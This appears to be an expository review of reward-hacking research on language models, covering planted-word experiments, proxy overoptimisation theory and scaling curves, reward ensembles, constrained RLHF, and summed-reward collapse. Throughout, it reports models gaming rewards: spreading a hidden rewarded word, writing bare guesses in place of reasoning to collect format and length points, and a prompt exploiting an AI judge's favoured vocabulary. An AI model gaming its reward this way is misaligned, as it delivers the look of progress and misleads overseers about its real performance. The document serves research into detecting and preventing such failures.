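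Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes an experiment with a deliberately planted flaw. The company, which hosts reinforcement-learning runs, used Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. In most of the experiments, the prompts asked for short pieces of prose that followed a list of rules. One asked for a response about the benefits of exercise in exactly five sentences, with no commas and with the word "energy" at least twice. A program checked the rules, and the result was the visible reward. A second, hidden reward paid for including an arbitrary word, such as "silver", that the prompt never requested. With h as the weight of the hidden reward, the summed reward was

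R = (1 − h) × visible + h × hidden

Each run lasted 100 training steps with a batch size of 128. The description doesn't give the value of h, which matters because a larger h raises the reward for the hidden word and lowers the reward for following the rules.

Prime Intellect first tested whether a reward for a rare word would be safe from exploitation. For this test only, the prompt was an open-ended request for a story about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word.

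| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

The percentages match counts of 535, 50, 10, 3, 2 and 1 in a sample of 640 stories, so the starting rate for "Tuesday" may come from a single story, and the ranking of the three rarest words is uncertain. Still, a word that almost never appeared at the start was in nearly half the stories by the end, so rarity alone does little to stop a word from becoming common.

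Prime Intellect's experiments with six words in runs of 100 steps can't establish its conclusion that no level of rarity is safe. A behaviour has to occur at least once during training before it can earn a reward, and one with a probability of one in a billion might never occur in a run of this size. The company's list of conditions for exploitation includes a starting probability above zero.

The next experiment kept the prompts and the hidden reward the same but changed how the visible reward was calculated.

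| Visible reward | Its value during training | Steps until half the responses contained the hidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Pays only if every rule is followed | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Checks only the easiest rule | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pays if any one rule is followed | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

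The model learned the hidden word fastest when the visible task was impossible or already solved. Advantages depend only on differences in reward within a group, so a reward component that is equal for every response cancels out. If all the responses score 1.0 for following the rules, or all score 0, only the hidden word makes their total rewards differ. When the visible reward still varies, it accounts for part of the difference, and the hidden word has less influence on the update.

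The company also added a rule against words containing the letter "v", including "silver", but the model took up "silver" more readily. So many ordinary words contain a "v" that the rule limited how far the visible reward could rise. Once that reward levelled off, the model could improve the total mainly through the hidden reward. Penalising a known exploit can therefore encourage it if the penalty also makes the real task much harder.

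Instructions in the prompt had a similar effect. Use of the hidden word rose sharply at step 64 with no added instruction, and at step 41 when the prompt told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the rise came at step 66 without the instruction and step 53 with it. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely, even though the instruction was to avoid them. Telling the model that it could optimise for any scoring pattern gave inconsistent results: the smaller model took up the word at step 51, but the larger one didn't within 100 steps.

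Prime Intellect argues from these results that reward hacking, its term for exploiting gaps in a reward, is a problem of training dynamics as well as of badly specified rewards. The table supports a limited version of this claim. The exploit existed only because of the planted reward, and a moderately difficult task delayed it, but the hidden word still reached half the responses in all five settings. The company gives only one figure for each setting, so small differences, such as 47 steps against 51, may be due to chance.

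The experiment is also weaker evidence about declining outcomes than its title suggests. In the run that averaged all the rules, the model improved at the requested task, with the visible reward rising from 0.67 to 0.95, while the hidden word spread. Prime Intellect did see the two rewards trade off against each other in some runs. It recommends checking for an exploit whenever the visible reward suddenly drops, but a steady visible reward would not have ruled one out.

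The company looked for other warning signs and found that the variance of the hidden reward within a group peaked within two steps of the point where half the responses contained "silver". This is partly because a yes-or-no reward earned by a proportion p of responses has a variance of p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. The peak comes too late to be an early warning. The rise before it is more useful, since the variance has already reached 0.09, over a third of its maximum of 0.25, when one response in ten contains the word. But an engineer can calculate the variance only for a reward component that is already logged.

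Someone who didn't know which word was rewarded could still notice changes in how often other words appeared. When Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday", the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. The model seemed to be writing a different type of story, in which a day of the week fitted better. Rewarding "copper" had almost no such side effect, because a copper key or a copper-coloured leaf fits easily into a story set in a forest, so exploits that suit the task are harder to detect this way.

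### How each problem came to light

| Case | What looked good | What revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Reward-model score | A separate experiment that rewarded length alone |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Helpfulness reward | A separate evaluation on programming contests |
| GPT-4o | Offline evaluations and A/B tests | Testers' impressions before launch, then monitoring of use and feedback after it |
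| Google's small run | Fewer mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning | Analysis of the solutions themselves |
| Planted word | Visible reward, in the runs where it rose | The curve of the planted component |

The curve of a single reward component was enough to reveal the problem only in Prime Intellect's experiment, where the researchers knew which component to distrust. At DeepSeek and Google, the faulty component's curve looked like progress, and researchers found the problem when they compared it with something else. Component curves are more useful when one of the components measures what declines, as accuracy did in the run that Yuan and colleagues recorded.

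These cases can't show how often each detection method works in practice. An engineer who sees a reward component drop and quickly fixes the reward weights usually has nothing to publish, so published accounts probably over-represent the failures that component curves missed.

Of the five cases, GPT-4o is the only one in which the faulty model reached the public, and the only one in which the early warning came from testers' impressions rather than a measurement. The testers felt that something was wrong with the model but couldn't identify it, and OpenAI gave their doubts less weight than two sets of favourable numbers. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on the basis of such judgments, even when the A/B tests look good.

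## First view: each component is a flawed measure that helps only up to a point

DeepSeek's team blamed a flawed helpfulness reward for the fall in R1's programming performance. If they were right, the fault lay in one component, regardless of the others in the sum. On the first view, this is normal because every component is a proxy, and raising it improves the intended outcome only up to a certain value, its proxy point.

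### How demanding a safe proxy would be

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when training on a proxy could make behaviour worse. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under the true reward, and J₂(π) its average under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

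J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π′ to π then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If the set of policies contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. The definition allows ties, so an unhackable proxy may give equal scores to two policies with different true rewards.

The paper's example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy can also be hackable because it ignores differences in value. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together)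 above cleaning the kitchen.

This robot has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. If it can also choose between them at random, the first proxy becomes unsafe too. A robot that cleans only the attic, one day in ten, scores 0.1 on that proxy. One that cleans the kitchen every day scores 0, but the owner would much prefer it.

The main theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. Suppose a set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. Then any two rewards that are unhackable on the set, and that don't score all its policies equally, must rank its policies identically. An unhackable proxy therefore either scores every policy equally, which gives no training signal, or already ranks every policy correctly. The theorem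 applies to the set of all policies and to the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best score, so ignoring bad policies doesn't avoid this result.

A short argument shows why this holds for policies that can pick a plan at random at the start and keep to it. If two rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Each reward can be rescaled so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Tossing a coin to choose between these two policies then scores 0.5 on both rewards. A policy that scores 0.6 on the true reward and 0.4 on the proxy is better than the coin toss on the true reward but worse on the proxy, so the rewards are hackable. They can be unhackable only if every policy has the same score on both scales. Skalse and colleagues give a longer proof for policies that consider only the current state.

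With a finite set of policies, useful safe proxies can exist. Skalse and colleagues stated that one exists whenever at least two of the policies differ in how often they take each action in each state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition to require that these visit counts not all lie on one straight line. The correction is needed because, with only two policies, any proxy that scores them differently either matches the true ranking or reverses it.

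The theorem's implications for language models are less clear. A model has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are combinations of context and next word, so the policies it can represent don't contain an open set in the theorem's sense. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of infinite policy sets of this kind, one that allows a safe simplification of the reward and one that doesn't. They still conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable", which is a reasonable guess but goes further than their proof.

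They also say their definition is arguably too strict. Under it, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable with respect to human values if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but no one expects training to reach that policy. The theorem shows that a harmful step exists somewhere in the set of policies, but experiments are needed to find out whether training takes it.

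### What happens to a quality the reward omits

A reward usually leaves out something the designers care about, as the COVID reward in Pan and colleagues' experiments left out political cost. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the effect of such omissions. In the model, people are better off when any of several attributes of the world rises, but the reward covers only some of them. Each attribute has a minimum value, and because resources are limited, raising one can require lowering another. If the system settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the system could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the reward covers.

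One example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each (the starting values are invented). Utility is then 17.6. As the system raises the two rewarded attributes together, utility climbs to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The reward is then 10 and can still rise to 14.1. When it reaches 14.1, diversity and well-being have fallen to 0, and utility is also 14.1, lower than at the start.

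The loss in this example has a limit, but the paper also proves when the loss is unlimited. It requires that, for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a compact set. Loosely, no attribute can go to plus or minus infinity while the state remains feasible and acceptable. This condition holds if and only if optimising any continuous reward that rises with some attributes and ignores the rest eventually lowers utility to any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for the condition to hold, because each further unit of a rewarded attribute then adds less utility for the resources it uses.

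Adding components therefore doesn't remove the danger while any attribute is missing from the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the reward as the system improves, which a weighted sum with fixed weights doesn't allow. At each stage, the designers reward the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource, and they switch when others become more valuable. Under the model's assumptions, this guarantees improvement as long as the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how often the designers check it.

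The model assumes that the system optimises to completion. A real training run stops before then, so designers need to know how much optimisation it takes to reach the turning point.

### The rise and fall, measured

Locating the turning point takes many quality judgments, which are expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to judge 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90% of those judgments. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised answers for a proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

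They did this using reinforcement learning with PPO and using best-of-n sampling, in which the language model generates n answers to a prompt and the answer with the highest proxy score is selected. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, and a larger n means stronger optimisation. Its KL divergence from ordinary sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms.

The results were easiest to describe in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. With the starting model's gold score set to 0, the gold scores followed

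best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The researchers fitted α and β to the data separately for each method. Roughly, α reflects how much quality the model gains as it moves away from its starting behaviour, and β reflects how quickly those gains shrink.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). (α/(2β) is the distance at which the maximum occurs, although a caption in the paper calls it the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β times that distance.

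For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4.

| Answers sampled, n | KL divergence | d | Gold score (invented α and β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so going from 147 samples to 1,000 lowers the gold score only slightly. By 60,000 samples, a third of the gain is gone. For reinforcement learning, with the also invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72, and the whole gain is gone by d = 7.39.

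Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it predicted the gold scores well up to n = 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a curve fitted after seeing all the data. The reinforcement-learning formula has a known flaw near the start, where its slope is infinite.

With better proxies, over-optimisation set in later. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as they grew. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect from Pan and colleagues' phase transitions. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

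A KL penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much like stopping training early. Setting the penalty well requires already knowing roughly where the gold score peaks. KL divergence was also a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it for the same improvement.

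These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 samples was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. That is higher than the gold score for the sponge, the correct answer, so the gold model is an imperfect measure too. The experiment measures how far a small reward model departs from a large one, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out any gap between the gold model and what people want.

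### Several reward models for the same quality

Errors in one reward model might not appear in others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model design with open models and trained five proxies on the same data, each from a different random start. Unlike the components of a summed reward, all five estimate the same quality. The researchers combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

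One badly inflated score can pull up the average, but the lowest score is safe as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer. In some runs, the team flipped a quarter of the gold model's verdicts to imitate disagreement among human judges. With these noisy labels, best-of-n on the average score over-optimised. The other two methods showed no over-optimisation up to 12,500 samples, with or without the noise. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% without noise and 75% with it.

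In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. But the five models shared their training data and architecture, so they could also share mistakes. If all five overrate the same answer, even the lowest score is too high.

### Two components with different proxy points

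The experiments with gold models involved estimating only one quality. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied the same question using a reward with two components. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to read a snippet of conversation and write the next line, using DailyDialog, a collection of transcribed conversations.

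The first component was METEOR, which scores how closely the model's line matches what the person in the transcript said, based on shared words, synonyms and phrasing. The second was an intent score. A classifier sorted each line into a category such as informing, questioning or directing, and the model scored 1 if its line had the same category as the person's and 0 otherwise.

Human ratings were too expensive, so the team built an evaluation score by averaging other automatic metrics, three for the lexical quality of the text and three for its diversity. The researchers state that they picked these metrics so that Goodhart's law would hold for both rewards, and that they weren't trying to model human preferences. Because they designed the experiment to produce peaks, it can show how two peaks interact but not how common such peaks are.

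The team first trained the model on one component at a time, with no KL penalty. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell as the component increased. Each run used a single reward, so summing can't have caused the decline. The same is true of the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

The researchers then plotted the evaluation score against both components, fitted a surface to the data and found its peak. The peak was not at the pair of values the separate runs had suggested. The components are correlated, since a line that closely matches the original usually has the same intent, so training on one also changes the other. A proxy point measured for one component alone may therefore be wrong once that component is part of a sum. The joint optimum is also a prediction from the fitted surface, since none of the individual runs had reached it.

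The usual remedy for over-optimisation is to stop training when quality peaks, but a run has only one stopping time. The constrained runs used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. Suppose METEOR reaches 0.23 at step 50,000 and intent reaches 0.48 at step 100,000. Stopping at step 50,000 leaves intent too low, while continuing to step 100,000 pushes METEOR well past the point where it helps. Different weights could make both reach their thresholds at the same step, but only for the training length used to choose those weights.

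### Training each component to its threshold

Moskovitz and colleagues replaced the fixed weights with weights that change during training. They borrowed the method of Lagrange multipliers, which turns a problem with constraints into one without them. With v₀ as the average value of a main objective, vᵢ as the average value of component i and θᵢ as its threshold, the training problem is

max over policies, min over μ ≥ 0, of v₀ + Σ μᵢ(vᵢ − θᵢ)

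Each multiplier μᵢ is the current weight on its component. After the model writes a batch of lines, the algorithm compares each component's score with its threshold. It raises the multiplier if the score is too low and lowers it if the score is above the threshold. The model then trains on an advantage that mixes the objective and the components according to these weights, and the cycle repeats.

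In the two most successful versions, the main objective was to stay close to the starting model, measured by KL divergence. Once the components reach their thresholds, training no longer favours moving further away. One version allows multipliers to become negative, so the algorithm pushes a component back down if it overshoots. With positive multipliers only, the algorithm can only stop pushing the component up.

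| Method | What it trains for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | A high weighted sum, with a KL penalty | Lower evaluation score than the two best methods |
| PPO-SAT | Each component as near its threshold as possible, with fixed weights | Lower evaluation score than the two best methods |
| All-PPO | A high weighted sum, with each component at or below its threshold | Kept below the thresholds, but training was unstable |
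| μ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model, with each component at or above its threshold | Second best; intent overshot its threshold |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model, with each component exactly at its threshold | Best by a small margin at the end |

The team allowed ten preliminary runs for choosing the fixed weights and ten for finding the thresholds, so the comparison was fair in that respect. When they trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long as planned, ξ-PPO was more stable. Lowering its thresholds by 10% sped up early progress but reduced the final score, and raising them by 10% also hurt performance. The joint thresholds worked better than those from the separate runs, which supports the claim that correlation between the components matters.

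All-PPO is the most literal version of "maximise each component, but not too much", and it failed in practice. Its multipliers oscillated, and the component scores oscillated with them. The theory guarantees only that the averages over training converge, so the final policy can be poor.

To avoid the preliminary runs, the team also tried searching for thresholds during a single run of twice the usual length. The algorithm tried a set of thresholds, trained the model towards them and used the resulting evaluation score to choose the next set. It performed well and saved computing time, although some runs settled on a local maximum instead of the best thresholds. The search was easier than it would be for a reward with six components, because this reward had only two and the range of achievable scores was small.

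All these methods need the evaluation score to find the thresholds, so the score guided training even though it was never a training reward. The team also used it to judge the results. The gains over PPO therefore show that thresholds help when designers can measure the outcome at least occasionally, but not that readers would have preferred the resulting conversations.

### Flawed proxies that cause no fall

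A proxy can be wrong without making the true reward rise and then fall. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest case, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is correct, so the highest-scoring answer is always the best one, however many answers are sampled.

Random error can be harmless in a similar way. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent noise, where both follow a normal distribution. If an answer's proxy score is some amount above average, its expected true reward is above average by that amount multiplied by

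Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

When the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the true reward, and the other half comes from selecting answers whose errors happen to raise their scores. The proxy exaggerates progress, but the true reward still rises with it. Gao and colleagues' gold scores did fall, so they infer that there was another cause, and they mainly suspect answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, for example, a proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

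The theory of best-of-n and similar methods also allows for several outcomes. According to Wahi's summary of the analysis in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025), the true reward can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. Khalaf and colleagues call the rise and fall an inevitable property of a broad class of methods that select among a model's outputs, but given these four patterns, they can't mean that every flawed proxy leads to a decline. For cases where the true reward does rise and then fall, they offer an algorithm called HedgeTune, which looks for the strength of selection at which to stop.

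A proxy can also improve while the outcome stays flat. In a production case reported by Wahi, an automatic change to a prompt raised an AI judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

These cases narrow the first view without refuting it. A component has a proxy point only if its error favours worse behaviour and training moves the policy towards that behaviour. Distance from the starting model is only a rough guide to when this will happen. Wahi points out that an exploit can lie close to the starting behaviour, and that the proxy can score a distant policy correctly.

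The first view can also be applied without enough evidence. In the run that Yuan and colleagues recorded, accuracy was itself a component, and it fell while the sum rose. Another component may have passed its proxy point, but to support that explanation someone would have to measure where the point lies, for example by training on that component alone. Moskovitz and colleagues did this for their two components.

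### Guarantees and forecasts

Two papers from 2026 try to predict how much a flawed proxy can be trusted. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy is r-correlated with the true reward if their correlation is r > 0 over the situations and actions that a trusted reference policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. This is narrower than over-optimisation. If accuracy starts at 0.40, peaks at 0.60 and ends at 0.50, the run has over-optimised the proxy, but it has not hacked the reward if the starting policy is the reference, because the final policy is still better.

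The correlation covers only familiar behaviour, so it places no limit on the true reward in situations the reference policy never meets. Liu and colleagues therefore train the policy against the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. With rewards measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

where P is the gain in the proxy and χ² measures how far the new policy's pattern of situations and actions has moved from the reference policy's. The proof requires the new policy to stay within situations and actions that the reference policy also encounters.

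| Gain in proxy, P (invented) | Distance, χ² (invented) | Guaranteed gain in true reward if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 2.0 | 15 | −0.39 |

In this example, the true reward may still be rising after the proxy doubles, but the correlation no longer guarantees it.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, including versions of the traffic, COVID and glucose tasks from Pan and colleagues. It had better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalises distance from the reference policy, and it was competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case results are partly expected, since the method trains for the worst case. In the language-model task, an ensemble of reward models improved only slightly on the reference policy, a less favourable result than Coste and colleagues obtained. Users have to supply r, which they can't measure without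 the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use human ratings instead of a gold model. Their method, PACE, takes a set of texts that people have rated more than once and predicts how average human-rated quality would change if one gradually favoured texts with higher proxy scores. In terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, the prediction is

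gain = A × d + B × d²

This has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, with A in place of α and B in place of −β, but here the formula is derived as an approximation for small changes, and the coefficients come from ratings collected before any optimisation. A depends on how strongly the proxy and human ratings vary together, and B depends on whether that relationship weakens or strengthens among the texts the proxy favours. Two proxies with the same correlation with human ratings can therefore lead to different gains.

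In one test, the proxy was GPT-4o's scores for a set of summaries. The researchers estimated A and B from 30% of the summaries and predicted the gain in human rating on the rest. At a KL divergence of 0.10, that gain averaged 0.068 points. The prediction was off by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.017 when they left out B.

The forecast fitted real training less well. When Choi and colleagues trained a language model on preferences derived from one reward model and scored the results with another, the gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would have given at the same distance. The forecasts also cover only gentle optimisation, up to a KL divergence of about 0.10, whereas choosing the better of two answers gives a divergence of 0.19. A negative B indicates that gains are starting to level off, but the researchers don't treat it as a prediction of decline. PACE can therefore help a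 team decide whether a component is worth optimising, but it can't locate the component's proxy point.

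## Second view: adding the components up is itself a fault

On the first view, at least one component becomes a poor measure of the intended outcome when training optimises it too far. Yuan and colleagues attribute the failure to adding the components together, even when every component is valid. They call this failure reward-profile collapse and divide it into two steps, profile aliasing and shortcut lock-in.

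Profile aliasing occurs when different sets of component scores, or profiles, add up to the same total. The paper's reward for mathematics problems has three components (accuracy, format and length), each scored from 0 to 1 with a weight of 1. A correct answer that is badly formatted and too long has the profile [1, 0, 0] and a total of 1. A wrong answer that is well formatted but too long, [0, 1, 0], has the same total, so training treats the two alike.

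Any single score rates some different answers equally, which does harm only when the designers value one of those answers more than another. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compares giving a length reward to all answers with giving it only to correct ones. When all answers received it, short wrong answers and long correct answers got similar rewards, and the trained model was less accurate.

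The second step is shortcut lock-in. Most rollouts can earn the easy components, so these improve first, and the model settles on answers with the profile [0, 1, 1]. Such an answer totals 2, while a correct answer that fails the other two checks totals 1. The profile [1, 1, 1] still scores highest, with 3, but according to Yuan and colleagues, correct answers are by then too rare among the rollouts for training to reinforce them.

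Format doesn't always improve first. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained models to call software tools. Correctness levelled off around step 25 to 30, and format stayed near zero until then. Correctness was scored from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1, so the wider range probably acted as a larger weight.

### The mathematics run

Yuan and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO with groups of eight. Between steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Format and length must therefore have risen by a combined 0.696, from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2.

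If length is treated as all or nothing, these averages imply that at most 11.7% of the rollouts at step 40 failed on format or length. 9.0% were correct, so at least 79% were wrong but well formatted and within the length limit. Responses also became much shorter during the collapse.

The team tested the finished models on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, and on problems from two American school competitions, AMC and the harder AIME. The table shows average scores across the three tests, out of 100.

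| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| Fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.92 | 97.17 | 97.06 | 80.05 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

With equal fixed weights, the mean of the three criteria rose by 29 points while accuracy fell by 18. An evaluation that averages the same criteria as the reward therefore hides the drop in accuracy, even on new problems. It would also rank the model with the highest accuracy below both models trained with fixed weights.

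The same equal weights didn't harm every model. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base's accuracy rose from 8.49 to 15.87, and its format score rose from 19.93 to 97.80. It had few correct answers to lose, and some of the accuracy gain may have come from learning to put the answer where the checker could find it.

Results were also mixed in a question-answering task that rewarded correctness and citations. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's correctness score fell from 21.67 to 14.83 as its citation score rose from 38.87 to 71.71. On the other set, both scores improved. In one failed answer, a model cited the document that named the right person but described a government department instead of naming them.

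The main results come from single training runs. The team also did not report a run trained on accuracy alone, so it is unclear how the model would have performed without the other two rewards.

### A comparison with training on correctness alone

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) include that comparison in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They trained a version of Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer of fewer than 200 tokens. The table shows the share of held-out problems that each model solved in at least one of four attempts.

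| Training reward | Problems solved | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 |
| Correctness 0.9, brevity 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 |
| Brevity paid only on correct answers | 0.581 | 175 |

Under equal weights, the model stopped working through the problems and wrote only a final answer. It still solved nearly three times as many problems as before training, because it had solved so few then. A team that compared it only with the starting model would have seen both correctness and brevity improve, and would have missed that it fell two-thirds short of the achievable performance.

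With the gated reward in the last row, 33% of the model's answers were both correct and under 200 tokens, compared with 12% after training on correctness alone, and its overall accuracy was only about 5 percentage points lower. The model could therefore be both brief and correct on at least some problems, which supports the view that the fault lay in how the rewards were combined.

Li and colleagues also give a mathematical model of the problem. The policy can choose a shortcut, which always earns the easy reward and earns the correctness reward with probability η. Or it can make a serious attempt, which earns both rewards with probability η and otherwise earns only the correctness reward with probability ρ. If the rewards have equal weights of 1, the shortcut's expected total is higher by

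(1 − η)(1 − ρ)

This is positive whenever both probabilities are below 1. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the shortcut is correct 10% of the time and has an expected total of 1.10. The serious attempt is correct 91% of the time but has an expected total of 1.01, because it usually misses the easy reward. Li and colleagues prove that if training follows GRPO's average update, the policy ends up always choosing the shortcut, wherever it starts.

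This is a different failure from lock-in. In the case Yuan and colleagues describe, the profile with the highest sum is the right one, but it is hard to reach. In the model by Li and colleagues, no behaviour reliably earns both rewards, and the shortcut has the highest total. One could therefore blame the weights instead of the addition. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for the easy reward, the shortcut totals 0.19 and the serious attempt 0.83.

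Better weights did not reliably fix the problem. Li and colleagues tried the 0.9 and 0.1 weights on two models, each with two different easy rewards, and correctness collapsed in three of the four cases. They attribute this to how GRPO rescales rewards within a group.

### What the length reward paid for

The claim that addition alone caused the collapse depends on the length reward being valid. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, it didn't favour short answers as such. An answer of L tokens scored

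max(1 − max(L − 2,800, 0)/200, 0)

The length reward was 1 for every answer up to 2,800 tokens, then fell steadily to 0 at 3,000 tokens, where generation stopped. A 300-token guess therefore received the same length reward as a 2,700-token solution.

The difficulty arises on problems the model can't finish in 3,000 tokens. An answer cut off at the limit scores 0 for length and, because it lacks the closing tag, 0 for format. It usually has no final answer to check either. A quick wrong guess in the right format scores 2.

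We can use the published scores to estimate roughly when guessing increases the expected reward. Suppose the length score before training is the share of answers that finished in time, and suppose the model has since learned to format every finished answer correctly. A correct answer then gets a reward of 3, a finished wrong answer 2 and an unfinished one 0.

| Problems | Correct before training | Length score before training | Estimated total for a full attempt | Correct after training with equal weights |
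|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 86.4% | 86.5 | 2.59 | 72.0% |
| AMC | 55.3% | 56.9 | 1.69 | 33.8% |
| AIME | 26.0% | 25.8 | 0.78 | 6.8% |

At the start of training, a full attempt at the harder AMC and AIME problems earned less on average than the 2 points for a neat wrong guess, so the equal-weighted sum favoured guessing. Training could also teach the model to reason more concisely, which would raise the value of a full attempt.

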